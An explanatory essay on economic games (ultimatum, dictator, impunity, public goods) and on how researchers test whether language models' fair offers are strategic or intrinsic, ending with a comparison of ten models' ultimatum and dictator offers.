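# Economic-game tests of whether language models' fairness is strategic or intrinsic

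## The games, and what strategic and intrinsic fairness mean

Economists use economic games, which are short decision problems with fixed rules and money at stake, to measure how people treat one another. Researchers have recently given the same games to large language models, the programs that write chatbots' replies, to find out whether models share money as people do and for the same reasons.

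Suppose a person plays two games, each with 100 dollars to divide with a different stranger. In the first, the stranger can refuse her offer, which leaves both with nothing, and she offers 45 dollars. In the second, the stranger has to accept whatever she gives, and she gives 25. Both amounts are ordinary for people; *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a comparison of models from several companies, puts typical human offers at 40 to 50 per cent when the other side can refuse and 20 to 30 per cent when it cannot. The second stranger has as much use for the money as the first, but he gets 20 dollars less because he can't hurt her by refusing. Fear of refusal can't explain the 25 dollars she still gives him, so that part of her behaviour needs a different explanation.

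### Three games and a selfish player

The first game is the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues first ran as an experiment in 1982. A proposer offers a split of a sum, and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The second game is the dictator game, in which one player divides the sum and the other has no move.

Economists compare real play with that of an imagined player who cares only about her own money. In the dictator game, she keeps the whole 100. In the ultimatum game, her best offer depends on what the responder will do with it. Economists usually analyze this with the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing her own plan while the others keep theirs. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything under 50 and the proposer offers 50. If she offers less, she gets nothing,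 and no change of plan would bring him more than the 50 he already has. An even split between two entirely selfish people can therefore be a Nash equilibrium. A split of 70 to 30 or 20 to 80 can be one too, if the responder plans to refuse anything less than his share of that split.

Backward induction, or working out a game from its last move to its first, removes nearly all of these equilibria. At the last move, the responder chooses between accepting an offer of, say, 1 dollar and getting nothing. If he cares only about money, he accepts, whatever he planned or threatened earlier. The proposer can foresee this and offers 1. Game theorists call an equilibrium that survives this test subgame perfect. With 100 tokens to divide, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* gives this equilibrium as an offer of 1, which the responder accepts.

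Real responders often refuse low offers, so a selfish proposer who knows this should not offer 1 dollar. If she offers *x* and the responder accepts with probability *p*(*x*), her expected earnings are (100 − *x*) × *p*(*x*). If 95% of responders would accept 40 dollars and only 30% would accept 10, offering 40 earns her 57 dollars on average, while offering 10 earns her 27. A proposer who is as selfish as the textbook player can therefore still make an offer that looks decent.

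The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each member decides how much to put in a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. If four people have 20 dollars each and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6, each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to every member, so the contributor loses 60 cents on it. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 dollars. If nobody contributes, each ends with 20. If one member contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that member ends with 44 dollars and the others with 24 each. Taking a share of the pot while contributing little or nothing is called free-riding. Contributing nothing earns a player the most whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium among selfish players is for nobody to contribute. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based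 Preferences* (2022), a review of how economists model such choices, counts this game among the most-studied social dilemmas, situations in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each person's own incentive works against it.

In a single round where players can't fine one another, free-riding carries no penalty. It can carry one if there are more rounds, because the others can stop contributing, or if players can pay to reduce one another's earnings. But if everyone in a repeated game knows which round is the last, selfish players contribute nothing in it. They then have no future cooperation to lose by free-riding in the round before, and by backward induction the same is true of every earlier round.

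The three games differ in the other player's power to retaliate, that is, to lower one's payoff in response to one's choice. Being able to refuse an offer does not always give a player this power. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, wrote stories structured like an ultimatum game but had trouble inventing reasons why a refusal would lower the proposer's payoff. They settled on a version in which a refusal wipes out only the responder's share. The responder can still refuse, perhaps out of injured pride, but a selfish proposer has no reason to care.

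### What remains when retaliation is impossible

Strategic fairness is sharing because the other side could otherwise make the sharer worse off. Intrinsic fairness is sharing that persists when the other side can do nothing in return. Researchers can tell them apart by removing the power to retaliate, keeping everything else the same and measuring how much sharing remains. *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) compared the ultimatum and dictator games to test whether fairness alone could account for proposers' offers. The offer gap is the average share offered in the ultimatum game minus the average share given in the dictator game. For the woman with the 100 dollars, it is 20 points.

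A formula helps to show where each kind of fairness would sit in a player's reasoning. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, write a player's satisfaction with an outcome as

*U* = *w* × (the other's payoff) + (1 − *w*) × (own payoff).

The weight *w* takes one value when the player is ahead and another when she is behind, and it falls if the other player has behaved badly. A selfish player has *w* = 0 throughout. A player with inequity aversion, who dislikes unequal payoffs, has a positive weight when ahead and a negative one when behind, so she would give up some of her own money to reduce a richer partner's payoff. A player who wants everyone to do well has a positive weight in both positions. When Charness and Rabin fitted the formula to their participants' choices, the weight was about 0.42 for players who were ahead and close to zero for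 players who were behind.

The formula doesn't include the fear of refusal, which is part of the player's forecast of what the other player will do. A player with *w* = 0 can still offer 45 dollars because she expects the other player to refuse anything lower. *Direct Tests*, another economics paper on social preferences, sorts games on the same basis, noting that beliefs about what others may do next can affect behaviour in the ultimatum game but are irrelevant in the dictator game.

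Economists often contrast strategic with altruistic generosity, but "altruistic" is too narrow a term for the giving that remains in the dictator game. Altruism is caring about the other person's payoff for its own sake, and it can conflict with fairness. Charness and Rabin had people choose between 400 units for each player and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other. About half chose the second option, giving up 25 units for a less equal outcome, which is generous but hard to call fair.

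Following a norm is a separate motive. According to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), dictators are expected to split equally, and those who give less feel psychological discomfort that grows with the distance from an equal split and with how much they mind breaking rules. Such a person may feel nothing for the recipient. They may also apply the same rule in the ultimatum game and offer half without considering refusal, which looks the same as a strategic offer from the outside. Intrinsic fairness, as defined here, describes what someone does once the threat of refusal is gone, so altruism, inequity aversion and norm-following can each produce it. An even-split default, a habit of dividing equally whatever the rules of the game, can also produce it, and with language models that possibility deserves at least as much attention as the others.

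### How a language model comes to play

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. Much of that writing concerns people haggling, sharing and complaining about unfair treatment, and some of it is research on these games. Developers then usually train the model further to follow requests and behave as an assistant, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. They may show it examples of good answers written by people. They may also have people rate its answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and adjust the first model until its answers score well.

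To run an experiment, a researcher writes a prompt that gives the model the rules of the game and asks for a decision. The number or choice in the reply counts as the model's move. One reply is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the prompt many times. How much the replies vary depends on a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always outputs the most probable continuation, so every run should give the same answer. At higher temperatures, it samples from the likely continuations, and the answers vary more.

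Researchers can also vary the prompt. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) turned a ten-dollar ultimatum game into a template with blanks for the offer, the proposer's name and the responder's name. They filled it in with 10,000 different pairs of names and every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10. This produced a large sample of prompts, but they all went to the same model, so the spread in the answers need not resemble the spread in a human population.

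Models have one advantage over people as subjects. A person who plays the dictator game right after the ultimatum game may guess what the experimenter is testing and change their behavior. A model that gets each game in a fresh prompt has no memory of the other game, so a researcher can give it two prompts that differ only in the sentence that lets the responder refuse the offer.

### Homo silicus

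Economists have long reasoned about *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who is rational and usually selfish. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) proposed *homo silicus*, a language model that a researcher gives endowments, information and preferences, then observes in an economic scenario. One of his tests used Charness and Rabin's dictator games, in which one player chooses between two fixed divisions. The table shows the six distinct choices with the payoffs and human results that Charness and Rabin report. The last three columns follow from the payoffs.

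| Left option (decider / other) | Right option (decider / other) | People choosing left | Best for the decider | Largest total | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 400 | 400 / 750 | 31% | tie | right | left |
| 400 / 400 | 375 / 750 | 52% | left | right | left |
| 200 / 800 | 0 / 0 | 100% | left | left | right |
| 600 / 300 | 500 / 700 | 67% | left | right | right |
| 700 / 200 | 600 / 600 | 27% | left | right | right |
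| 800 / 0 | 400 / 400 | 78% | left | tie | right |

Horton varied the model and the opening sentence of the prompt. He used four versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, of which text-davinci-003 was the most capable. In the opening sentence, he told the model that it cared only about fairness between the players, only about the total payoff, or only about its own payoff. In a fourth condition, he left the sentence out.

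With these instructions, text-davinci-003's choices matched the last three columns almost exactly. Under the selfish instruction, it chose the option that paid the decider most, and when the decider's payoff was the same either way, it chose the one that gave the other player more. Under the fairness instruction, it chose the smaller gap in all but one case, where it kept a split of 200 and 800 rather than leave both players with zero. Without any instruction, it chose the largest total, even when that left the decider with less. The three weaker models hardly responded to the instructions and nearly always picked the left option. Horton acknowledges that this may only reflect the order in which the options appeared.

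People disagreed with one another on five of the six choices. The model's choices varied only when Horton instructed it to play a fair, an efficient or a selfish character. He then calculated that a mix of roughly 15 per cent fair, 32 per cent efficient and 52 per cent selfish characters came closest to the human results.

These models are old, and we can infer little about current ones from their particular choices, but the design has two limits that would apply to any model. First, a model that acts fairly after reading that it cares only about fairness has followed an instruction, so the result doesn't show what it would do unprompted. Second, the recipient is powerless in all six choices. Charness and Rabin included dictator games to study preferences over outcomes without the influence of reciprocity, but such games can't show how a model's behavior changes when the recipient can retaliate.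 A model that keeps everything in a dictator game might offer half if the other player could refuse, or it might offer 1 dollar, and its dictator choices would look the same in both cases. Sharing is evidence against a purely strategic motive, provided that the model's answer depends on the rules at all, but the model might still share more under threat.

A later version of Horton's paper adds two-stage games from the same source, some of which contain something like a veto. In one, player A can take 500 for each player or let player B choose between 800 for A with 200 for B and nothing for either. Models given the three characters predicted human choices in the two-stage games far better than models without them. This result shows resemblance to people, but testing sensitivity to retaliation would require comparing the same division of money with and without the veto.

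Horton wanted language models to resemble people because he proposed them as an indirect way to study humans. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether a model shares because it weighs the other player's payoff or because its training text is full of people who share. The difference does matter for studying the model itself. Such a study must establish whether the model's offers and contributions respond to the other side's power to retaliate as people's do. If they do, it must also establish whether the cause is a calculation about what the other side will do, a preference about how the money ends up, or a habit copied from human writing.

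## What the gap between ultimatum and dictator offers can show

If researchers randomly assign people to the ultimatum game or the dictator game, a higher average offer in the ultimatum game shows that some proposers gave more because the responder could refuse. The size of this gap is harder to interpret because it depends both on how much players care about the other person and on what they expect that person to do.

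### A selfish proposer

Suppose a proposer cares only about her own money and has 100 dollars to divide. She expects responders to accept each offer with the probability shown in the second column.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Her average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 90 × 0.20 = 18 |
| 20 | 50% | 80 × 0.50 = 40 |
| 30 | 75% | 70 × 0.75 = 52.50 |
| 40 | 95% | 60 × 0.95 = 57 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 × 1.00 = 50 |

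Consider a proposer who offers 40 points in the ultimatum game but gives 0 as dictator, because she no longer has to worry about a refusal. Concern for the responder accounts for none of her 40-point gap.

Now suppose she expects more compliant responders, of whom 60% would accept 10 dollars and 95% would accept 20. Offering 10 earns her 54 dollars on average, offering 20 earns her 76, and offering 30 can't earn her more than 70. She offers 20, and her gap falls to 20 points only because her forecast has changed, since she is as selfish as before.

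A proposer can have entirely selfish reasons to offer well above the average of responders' smallest acceptable offers. In the model used by *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of both games, a selfish proposer who forecasts refusals correctly and doesn't mind risk offers exactly that average. I don't think this can be right in general, because the table gives a counterexample. If every responder's smallest acceptable offer is one of the five amounts listed, the average is 26 dollars. An offer of 26 would satisfy only half of the responders and earn 37 dollars, which is 20 less than an offer of 40 earns.

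### Adding a dislike of inequality

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed a formula for inequity aversion that economists still use. For two players, it is

*U* = own payoff − *a* × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − *b* × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0).

At most one of the two penalties applies at a time. The weight *a* is the utility a player loses for each dollar she is behind, and *b* is the utility she loses for each dollar she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is at least zero, less than one and no larger than *a*, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They consider *b* = 1 implausible because a player with that weight would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead. They put no upper limit on *a*. A player with *a* = 4 would give up a dollar to reduce a richer opponent's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

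This formula is related to Charness and Rabin's. When a player is ahead, it can be rewritten as *b* × (the other's payoff) + (1 − *b*) × (own payoff), so *b* is the weight *w* in their formula. When a player is behind, *w* equals −*a*.

To find what a dictator does, set the sum to 1 and let her give a share *s* of up to one half. She is ahead by 1 − 2*s*, so

*U* = (1 − *s*) − *b*(1 − 2*s*) = (1 − *b*) + (2*b* − 1)*s*.

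Each dollar she gives costs her a dollar and shrinks her lead by two. If *b* is above one half, each dollar given is worth the cost, so she gives until the split is even. If *b* is below one half, she gives nothing, and at exactly one half she is indifferent. She never gives more than half the money, because she would then be losing money and falling behind.

The responder's problem uses the other weight. If he accepts a share *s* below one half, he is behind by 1 − 2*s* and his satisfaction is *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). If he refuses, both players have nothing and his satisfaction is zero. He accepts when

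*s* ≥ *a* / (1 + 2*a*).

The responder's smallest acceptable offer is a fifth of the sum for *a* = 1/3, a third for *a* = 1 and four ninths for *a* = 4. It stays below one half however large *a* becomes, so a responder of this kind never refuses an even split.

A proposer whose *b* is above one half offers half in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, so her gap is zero. A proposer whose *b* is below one half weighs the risk of refusal in the ultimatum game as the selfish proposer does, and gives nothing in the dictator game, where the offer can't be refused. Fehr and Schmidt chose a mix of types to fit the ultimatum experiments available to them. Of their responders, 30% accept any offer, 30% reject anything below a quarter, 30% reject anything below a third and 10% reject anything below four ninths. The table shows their three types of proposer. The first three columns come from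 Fehr and Schmidt, and the last two follow from the dictator rule above.

| Share of proposers | Weight on being ahead (*b*) | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 33% | 0% | 33 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 44% | 0% | 44 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Average | | 43% | 20% | 23 |

The average gap is 23 points, but nobody in this population has a gap close to that, because some respond strongly to the threat of refusal and others ignore it. The most selfish group doesn't have the largest gap. A proposer with *b* = 0.25 slightly dislikes getting more than the responder, so she minds giving up money less than a selfish proposer does. She offers 44 per cent, which every responder accepts, while the selfish proposer offers only a third and takes a one-in-ten risk of refusal. Ranking people, or language models, from fair to selfish by the size of their gaps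 would therefore be wrong.

The 43 per cent figure does not test the theory, because Fehr and Schmidt chose the weights to match ultimatum offers. They also infer that the roughly 40 per cent of proposers who offer an even split have a *b* above one half, but a selfish proposer who expects very demanding responders would make the same offer. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* covers 145 later estimates of the weight on being behind and 144 of the weight on being ahead, from 40 articles, but economists still have not agreed on how the weights are distributed.

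The dictator gifts are a real prediction, because they played no part in choosing the weights. At the level of individuals, the prediction fails. Dictators should give half or nothing, but in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues about 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and suggest that the penalty for being ahead grows faster than the lead itself. The simplest case is to square the lead:

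*U* = (1 − *s*) − *b*(1 − 2*s*)².

For any *b* above one quarter, the best gift is then 1/2 − 1/(8*b*) of the sum, or 29 per cent when *b* = 0.6. The first few dollars are worth giving because the lead is large, but each gift shrinks the lead until giving more is no longer worthwhile.

A dictator who dislikes breaking a norm can have the same formula as one who dislikes inequality, and no record of their gifts in the ordinary game would then tell them apart. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, write the discomfort of breaking a norm as γ × (shortfall from the norm)², where γ is the strength of the wish to follow it. If the norm is an even split, a dictator who gives *s* falls short by 1/2 − *s*, and subtracting her discomfort from her payoff gives the squared formula above with γ = 4*b*.

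### What people offer and what they give

Güth and colleagues collected 79 offers in their 1982 experiment in Germany, with 4 to 10 marks at stake. Fehr and Schmidt report that 61% of the offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum and 8% were below 20%. Across the studies they pooled, with 875 offers from countries including Indonesia, Slovakia and the United States, the figures are 71% and 3.8%. Offers change little when the sum is larger. In one Indonesian session, the sum was worth three months of a participant's income, and 57% of proposers still offered 40% to 50% of it.

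Forsythe and colleagues ran both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes the dictator sessions. Dictators sat in one room and recipients in another, and each person played once with an anonymous partner. Participants read in their instructions that 5 or 10 dollars had "been provisionally allocated to each pair". In the 10-dollar dictator game, 21% of dictators gave nothing and 20% gave half, and the most common gift was 3 dollars. In the ultimatum game, 82% of proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the money, and nobody offered less than 20%.

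The ultimatum result didn't replicate when the money was imaginary, and dictators who played for real money gave differently from those who didn't. Doubling the sum made no difference in either game.

Pooled evidence gives a smaller gap. In Engel's 2011 meta-study of dictator games, the average gift was about 28%, and 64% of dictators gave something. In a 2004 meta-analysis of ultimatum games by Oosterbeek and colleagues, the average offer was 40%, and responders refused 16% of positive offers. The difference between the averages is 12 percentage points, about half the gap in Fehr and Schmidt's population. I wouldn't rely on that figure, though, because the two reviews cover different experiments, in different countries and with different rules.

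*Social preferences across different populations* gives a better comparison because it applies the same criteria to both games. It includes only studies in which partners were anonymous, roles were randomly assigned, at least 4 dollars of real money could be divided in at least eight ways, and participants had played no earlier game. It covers 96 average offers from ultimatum games and 144 average gifts from dictator games, with about 30 countries for each game. Ultimatum offers are less likely to differ detectably from dictator gifts in less economically developed countries.

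The reason is unclear. Engel found that dictators in less developed countries give more, which would narrow the gap. Fieldwork by Henrich and colleagues in small-scale societies found that people with less exposure to markets offer less in the ultimatum game, which would also narrow it, but the same line of work found that people in those societies give less as dictators too. Because the human gap varies by country, a language model with a gap of 5 points might resemble people in one country and not in another.

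Raising the stakes is another way to test the strategic account, because refusing a small share of a large sum is expensive. Andersen and colleagues ran ultimatum games with 916 people in villages in northeast India, with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) report in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* that as the sum grew, responders refused low offers less often and proposers offered a smaller share. We would expect this if proposers were anticipating how responders would react. The results fit poorly with Fehr and Schmidt's formula, in which the smallest acceptable offer is the same share of any sum. The smaller shares don't prove that proposers were calculating, because giving the same share of a larger sum also costs a kind proposer more.

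Fehr and Charness (2024) review the wider evidence on social preferences and conclude that purely selfish people are a minority. A positive gap between ultimatum and dictator offers is compatible with that conclusion, since proposers can both care about the responder and fear a refusal.

### Refusals that don't hurt the proposer

Moving from the ultimatum game to the dictator game removes the responder's power to punish a low offer, but it also removes his chance to respond at all. A proposer might offer more simply because someone will judge her offer. Researchers can separate the two effects with an impunity game, in which the responder can refuse the offer without reducing the proposer's payoff.

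Bolton and Zwick ran such a test in 1995, and Bolton and colleagues give the details. Proposers had $4 to divide and could choose an even split or one that favoured them. The uneven option ranged from $2.20 for the proposer and $1.80 for the responder to $3.80 and $0.20. Ten proposers played ten rounds, each time with a different responder. One group played this as an ultimatum game. A second group played an impunity version, in which a responder who refused an uneven split lost his own share while the proposer kept hers. A third group played the ultimatum version under a procedure that hid their choices from the experimenter.

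The measure was how often a pair played as selfish players would, with the proposer choosing the uneven split and the responder accepting it. In the last five rounds, this happened in 30% of the ordinary ultimatum games, 46% of the ultimatum games that the experimenter couldn't observe, and 100% of the impunity games. Proposers stopped offering even splits when a refusal couldn't hurt them, even though the responder could still show displeasure. The 70-point difference between the ordinary ultimatum games and the impunity games is hard to attribute to the small groups or to proposers having only two offers to choose from.

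Competition between responders can also make a refusal less effective. Güth, Marchand and Rullière (1997) had one proposer make a single offer to five responders. If at least one of them accepted, the proposer kept her part and a randomly chosen accepter received the offer. A responder's refusal could therefore hurt the proposer only if the other four also refused. By the fifth and last round, the average offer had dropped to 15% of the sum, and 71% of responders would have accepted an offer of zero. Fehr and Schmidt can explain this without assuming that anybody stopped caring about fairness. In their model's population, a group of five has an 83% chance of including at least one person who would accept any offer, and the other responders then can't prevent an unequal outcome.

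A researcher could also weaken the threat by degrees. Suppose a refusal leaves the proposer with a fraction *k* of the money she wanted to keep. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, an offer of *x* earns her

(100 − *x*) × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *k*).

If the chances are those in the first table and nobody accepts an offer of zero, her best offer is 40 dollars when *k* is 0, 30 when *k* is 0.5, 20 when *k* is 0.6 and zero when *k* is 0.8. This assumes that responders behave the same way at every *k*, which is a simplification, because refusing an offer punishes the proposer less as *k* rises. The pattern is still useful because a selfish proposer should lower her offer as *k* rises, while one who wants an even split for its own sake should keep her offer the same.

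Proposers gave less to responders with a useless veto than dictators gave to people with no veto, but other differences between the experiments could explain this. The impunity proposers never gave more than the minimum, whereas 79% of Forsythe's dictators gave something. Bolton and colleagues set out to explain this discrepancy and concluded that dictators decide how much to give out of the total they can earn in the session. The impunity proposers played ten games, while Forsythe's dictators played one. Five competing responders also received less than the average dictator gift, at 15%, but those offers fell over five rounds. A fair test would pair the same people with both kinds of partner, using the same sum, menu and number of rounds.

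Bolton and colleagues also noticed that dictators with several recipients showed little tendency to treat them equally. This fits badly with a dislike of inequality. The dictators seem instead to have decided how generous the situation required them to be, without much concern for who received the money.

### Do dictators give freely?

What a dictator gives counts as intrinsic fairness only if she has nothing to fear from anyone. The recipient can't punish her for a greedy choice, but the experimenter may be able to. She might worry that greed will keep her from being invited to future paid experiments, or she might just not want the experimenter to think badly of her. In the first case, her gift is strategic because the experimenter can make her worse off.

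Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues tested this in 1994 with a procedure that Bolton and colleagues describe. Twelve dictators each received an envelope with ten one-dollar bills and ten slips of blank paper. Each privately left any ten of these items in the envelope for the recipient and kept the rest. Two more dictators received only blank paper, so an envelope without money didn't prove that its sender had chosen to give nothing. The experimenter couldn't tell who had sent which envelope. About two thirds of the dictators gave nothing and fewer than 6% gave half.

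This is a large drop from Forsythe's results, but privacy may not be the cause. In another of Hoffman's treatments, the dictators had won their role by scoring well on a current-events quiz, and the instructions called them sellers who set a price. They gave about as little as the dictators with the envelopes, even though they had no special privacy. People who believe they earned the money may see less reason to share it. Bolton and colleagues tested the effect of observation directly and found none. They attribute the differences between studies to the written instructions. I find this more convincing than the privacy explanation, but a gift that shrinks when the instructions change is still a poor measure of a fixed preference.

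Dictators' giving may also depend on which options the game offers. In the usual game, the worst thing a dictator can do is give nothing, and some people may give a little to avoid being as greedy as the game allows. List (2007) and Bardsley (2008) tested this by adding an option to take money from the recipient. Keeping everything is then no longer the greediest choice, so a person who gave only to avoid that choice no longer has to give. Engel's meta-study found no significant effect of the taking option. However, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-examined how Engel had coded the studies and found an effect that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

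These objections make it risky to treat a gift of 28 per cent as a measure of a person's intrinsic fairness, because the same person might give 10 per cent under other instructions. But they don't explain why offers rise when the responder can refuse, as long as the experimenter watches both games equally and gives proposers the same options in both. In Bolton and Zwick's experiment, hiding the proposers from the experimenter raised selfish play by 16 percentage points, and making refusals harmless raised it by 70.

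The size of the gap can change even when the responder's power to reject offers does not, though. For example, if privacy halved the average dictator gift from 28 to 14 per cent and left ultimatum offers at 40 per cent, the gap would grow from 12 to 26 percentage points.

### Four explanations for a language model's offers

A language model that plays both games could be choosing its offers in at least four ways. It might prefer fair outcomes, in the sense of acting on a weight *b* above one half. It might calculate its own payoff, including the chance of refusal. It might copy the typical human offer for whichever game it recognises. Or it might split evenly by default.

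The table gives the offers each explanation predicts, in tokens out of 100. The first two columns cover the ordinary ultimatum and dictator games. In the third, the proposer keeps her share even if the responder refuses. The fourth is a dictator game in which each token is worth three times as much money to the recipient as to the dictator. The payoff-calculation row uses the acceptance chances from the first table, and the copying row uses the averages from the two meta-analyses.

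| Explanation | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Offer when refusal is harmless | Gift when tokens are worth triple to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for fairness | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Payoff calculation | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying the human figure | about 40 | about 28 | about 40, if the wording resembles the ultimatum game | about 28 |
| Even-split default | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

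A preference for fairness and an even-split default both predict an even split in each game, and so a gap of zero. Repeating the ordinary games or making refusal harmless wouldn't separate them, because the predictions would stay the same. Tripling the value of the recipient's tokens does, because half of the tokens is no longer half of the money. Out of 100 tokens, a player who wants equal payoffs gives 25, so that both players end up with 75. A player with the default gives 50 and ends up with 50, while the recipient gets 150.

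This test alone isn't conclusive, because a model that cares about the total payoff, or about the recipient, might also give 50 tokens or more. Researchers would therefore want to try other exchange rates. If tokens are worth three times as much to the dictator as to the recipient, a model that wants equal payoffs should give 75, and one that only wants a large total should give none. A model that splits the tokens evenly by default would give 50 at every exchange rate.

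Polachek and colleagues found that only five of the ten models they tested offered more when the responder could refuse, so a zero gap is possible for models. A player with a strong preference for fairness can understand the threat of refusal and still have no reason to change its offer, so a missing gap alone doesn't show that a model has failed to understand the threat.

A gap of human size can still come from pure payoff calculation. The selfish proposer with compliant responders offered 20 and gave 0, and that gap of 20 points is well within the human range. Pure payoff calculation predicts a dictator gift of zero, whereas people give about 28 per cent, but readers can't see this difference if a paper reports only the gap. Researchers should report both averages, and preferably the whole distribution of replies, because a model that gives half on some runs and nothing on others can have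 the same average as one that always gives a quarter.

Reporting both averages isn't enough if the model combines calculation with some concern for the other player. Under the squared formula with *b* = 0.6, the best dictator gift was 29 per cent. In the ultimatum game, with the acceptance chances from the first table, the same player's best choice among the five offers is 40 per cent. This player has a real preference and a sensible forecast of refusals, yet her choices almost match those of a model that has memorised the meta-analyses, which gives 28 and offers 40. No plausible number of replies on the ordinary games would separate the two, but they would act very differently in a situation that nobody has written about.

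To distinguish strategic calculation from a memorized answer, researchers have to change something that affects the calculation while keeping the familiar wording. They can tell the model that responders in this group have accepted every offer of 10 or more, in which case a calculating player should offer far less than 40. They can also make refusal harmless, or vary *k*, the fraction that the proposer keeps after a refusal. A model that has only learned the usual figure for the ultimatum game should still offer about 40. If a model's offers fall to 30 and then 20 as refusal becomes less of a threat, it can't just be copying the standard result.

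I would put most weight on the intermediate values of *k*. Bolton and Zwick's impunity results have been in print for three decades, so a model could have learned from them that people stop sharing when refusals are harmless. Its training data probably contains much less about what people offer when the proposer loses 40 per cent of her share after a refusal. However, a model that doesn't adjust its offers may have misunderstood the unfamiliar rules, so the researcher should also check that it can work out both players' payoffs after a refusal.

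## Whether language models offer more when an offer can be refused

Testing whether a language model responds to the threat of refusal requires its choices in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, but some early studies used only one. In *Prompting Fairness*, Henry (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, play 70 rounds as the dictator, with 100 dollars to divide each time. It gave exactly 50 dollars in 56 rounds, and its gift varied only when Henry had given it a character to play. As a rancher facing a millionaire, it gave less than half in eight rounds out of ten. Henry interprets these results as inequality aversion. Giving less to a millionaire fits that interpretation, but a default of splitting evenly would explain the many 50-dollar gifts just as well.

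Other work from 2024 suggests the same. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites Brookins and DeBacker, who had GPT play canonical strategic games, for the finding that models offer more than the selfish equilibrium predicts, though even a small offer can exceed that prediction. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Mei and colleagues among several teams whose models gave close to half as dictators. Schmidt and colleagues studied GPT-3.5 as an adviser and reported in their title that its altruistic advice responded to reciprocity but not to strategic risk, which is the risk from what another player may do next. If the same were true of the model's own choices, GPT-3.5 should offer about the same amount whether or not the other player can refuse.

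Before running both games, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro on the prisoner's dilemma in *Homo-Silicus*. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. Cooperation changed with both the size of the payoffs and the order in which the models saw them, and some models resembled people only under very specific circumstances. The game has no offer gap because neither player divides a sum or refuses a share.

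### Ten models in both games

In April 2026, Polachek and colleagues published results for ten models in the ultimatum game and the dictator game. Four came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1), two from Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two from Anthropic (Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5). The other two were DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5. The researchers used the instructions from the experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in Indian villages, adapting them for the dictator game.

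The sum in each prompt was 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 rupees. The proposer had either no prior wealth or 493 rupees, the average that one group of Andersen's participants had earned before the game. The researchers sent each model all 20 combinations of the two games, two wealth levels and five sums 150 times, for 3,000 replies per model. They left the temperature at its default and asked for only a number. GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed to give one, and at 2,000 rupees only 181 of its 300 dictator-game replies were usable. The other models each gave at most a handful of unusable replies.

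The table shows the shares as percentages of the sum, averaged over the four stakes that the villagers also faced. Polachek and colleagues report the ultimatum averages, and the dictator averages are calculated from the figures in their appendix. The gap is the difference between the two rounded averages. The last column gives the lowest and highest gap at any single stake, including 200,000 rupees.

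| Player | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Offer gap | Range of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45 | 31 | 14 | 1 to 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | 24 | 14 | 10 to 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | 14 | 14 | −6 to 19 |
| Opus 4.1 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 6 to 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 to 6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 39 | −2 | −15 to 20 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 46 | −12 | −19 to −5 |
| GPT-4 | 23 | 49 | −26 | −32 to −18 |
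| Kimi K1.5 | 6 | 37 | −31 | −47 to −12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 8 | −6 | −13 to 0 |
| Villagers | 19 | not tested | | |

Five models offered more when the responder could refuse, and five offered less. Andersen and colleagues ran no dictator game, so these differences can't be compared with a human difference under the same instructions. The human ultimatum average is also weighted toward small stakes, where people offered a larger share, because 201 of the 458 village proposers divided 20 rupees and only 24 divided 20,000. If each stake counted equally, as is nearly the case in the models' averages, the human average would be 17%.

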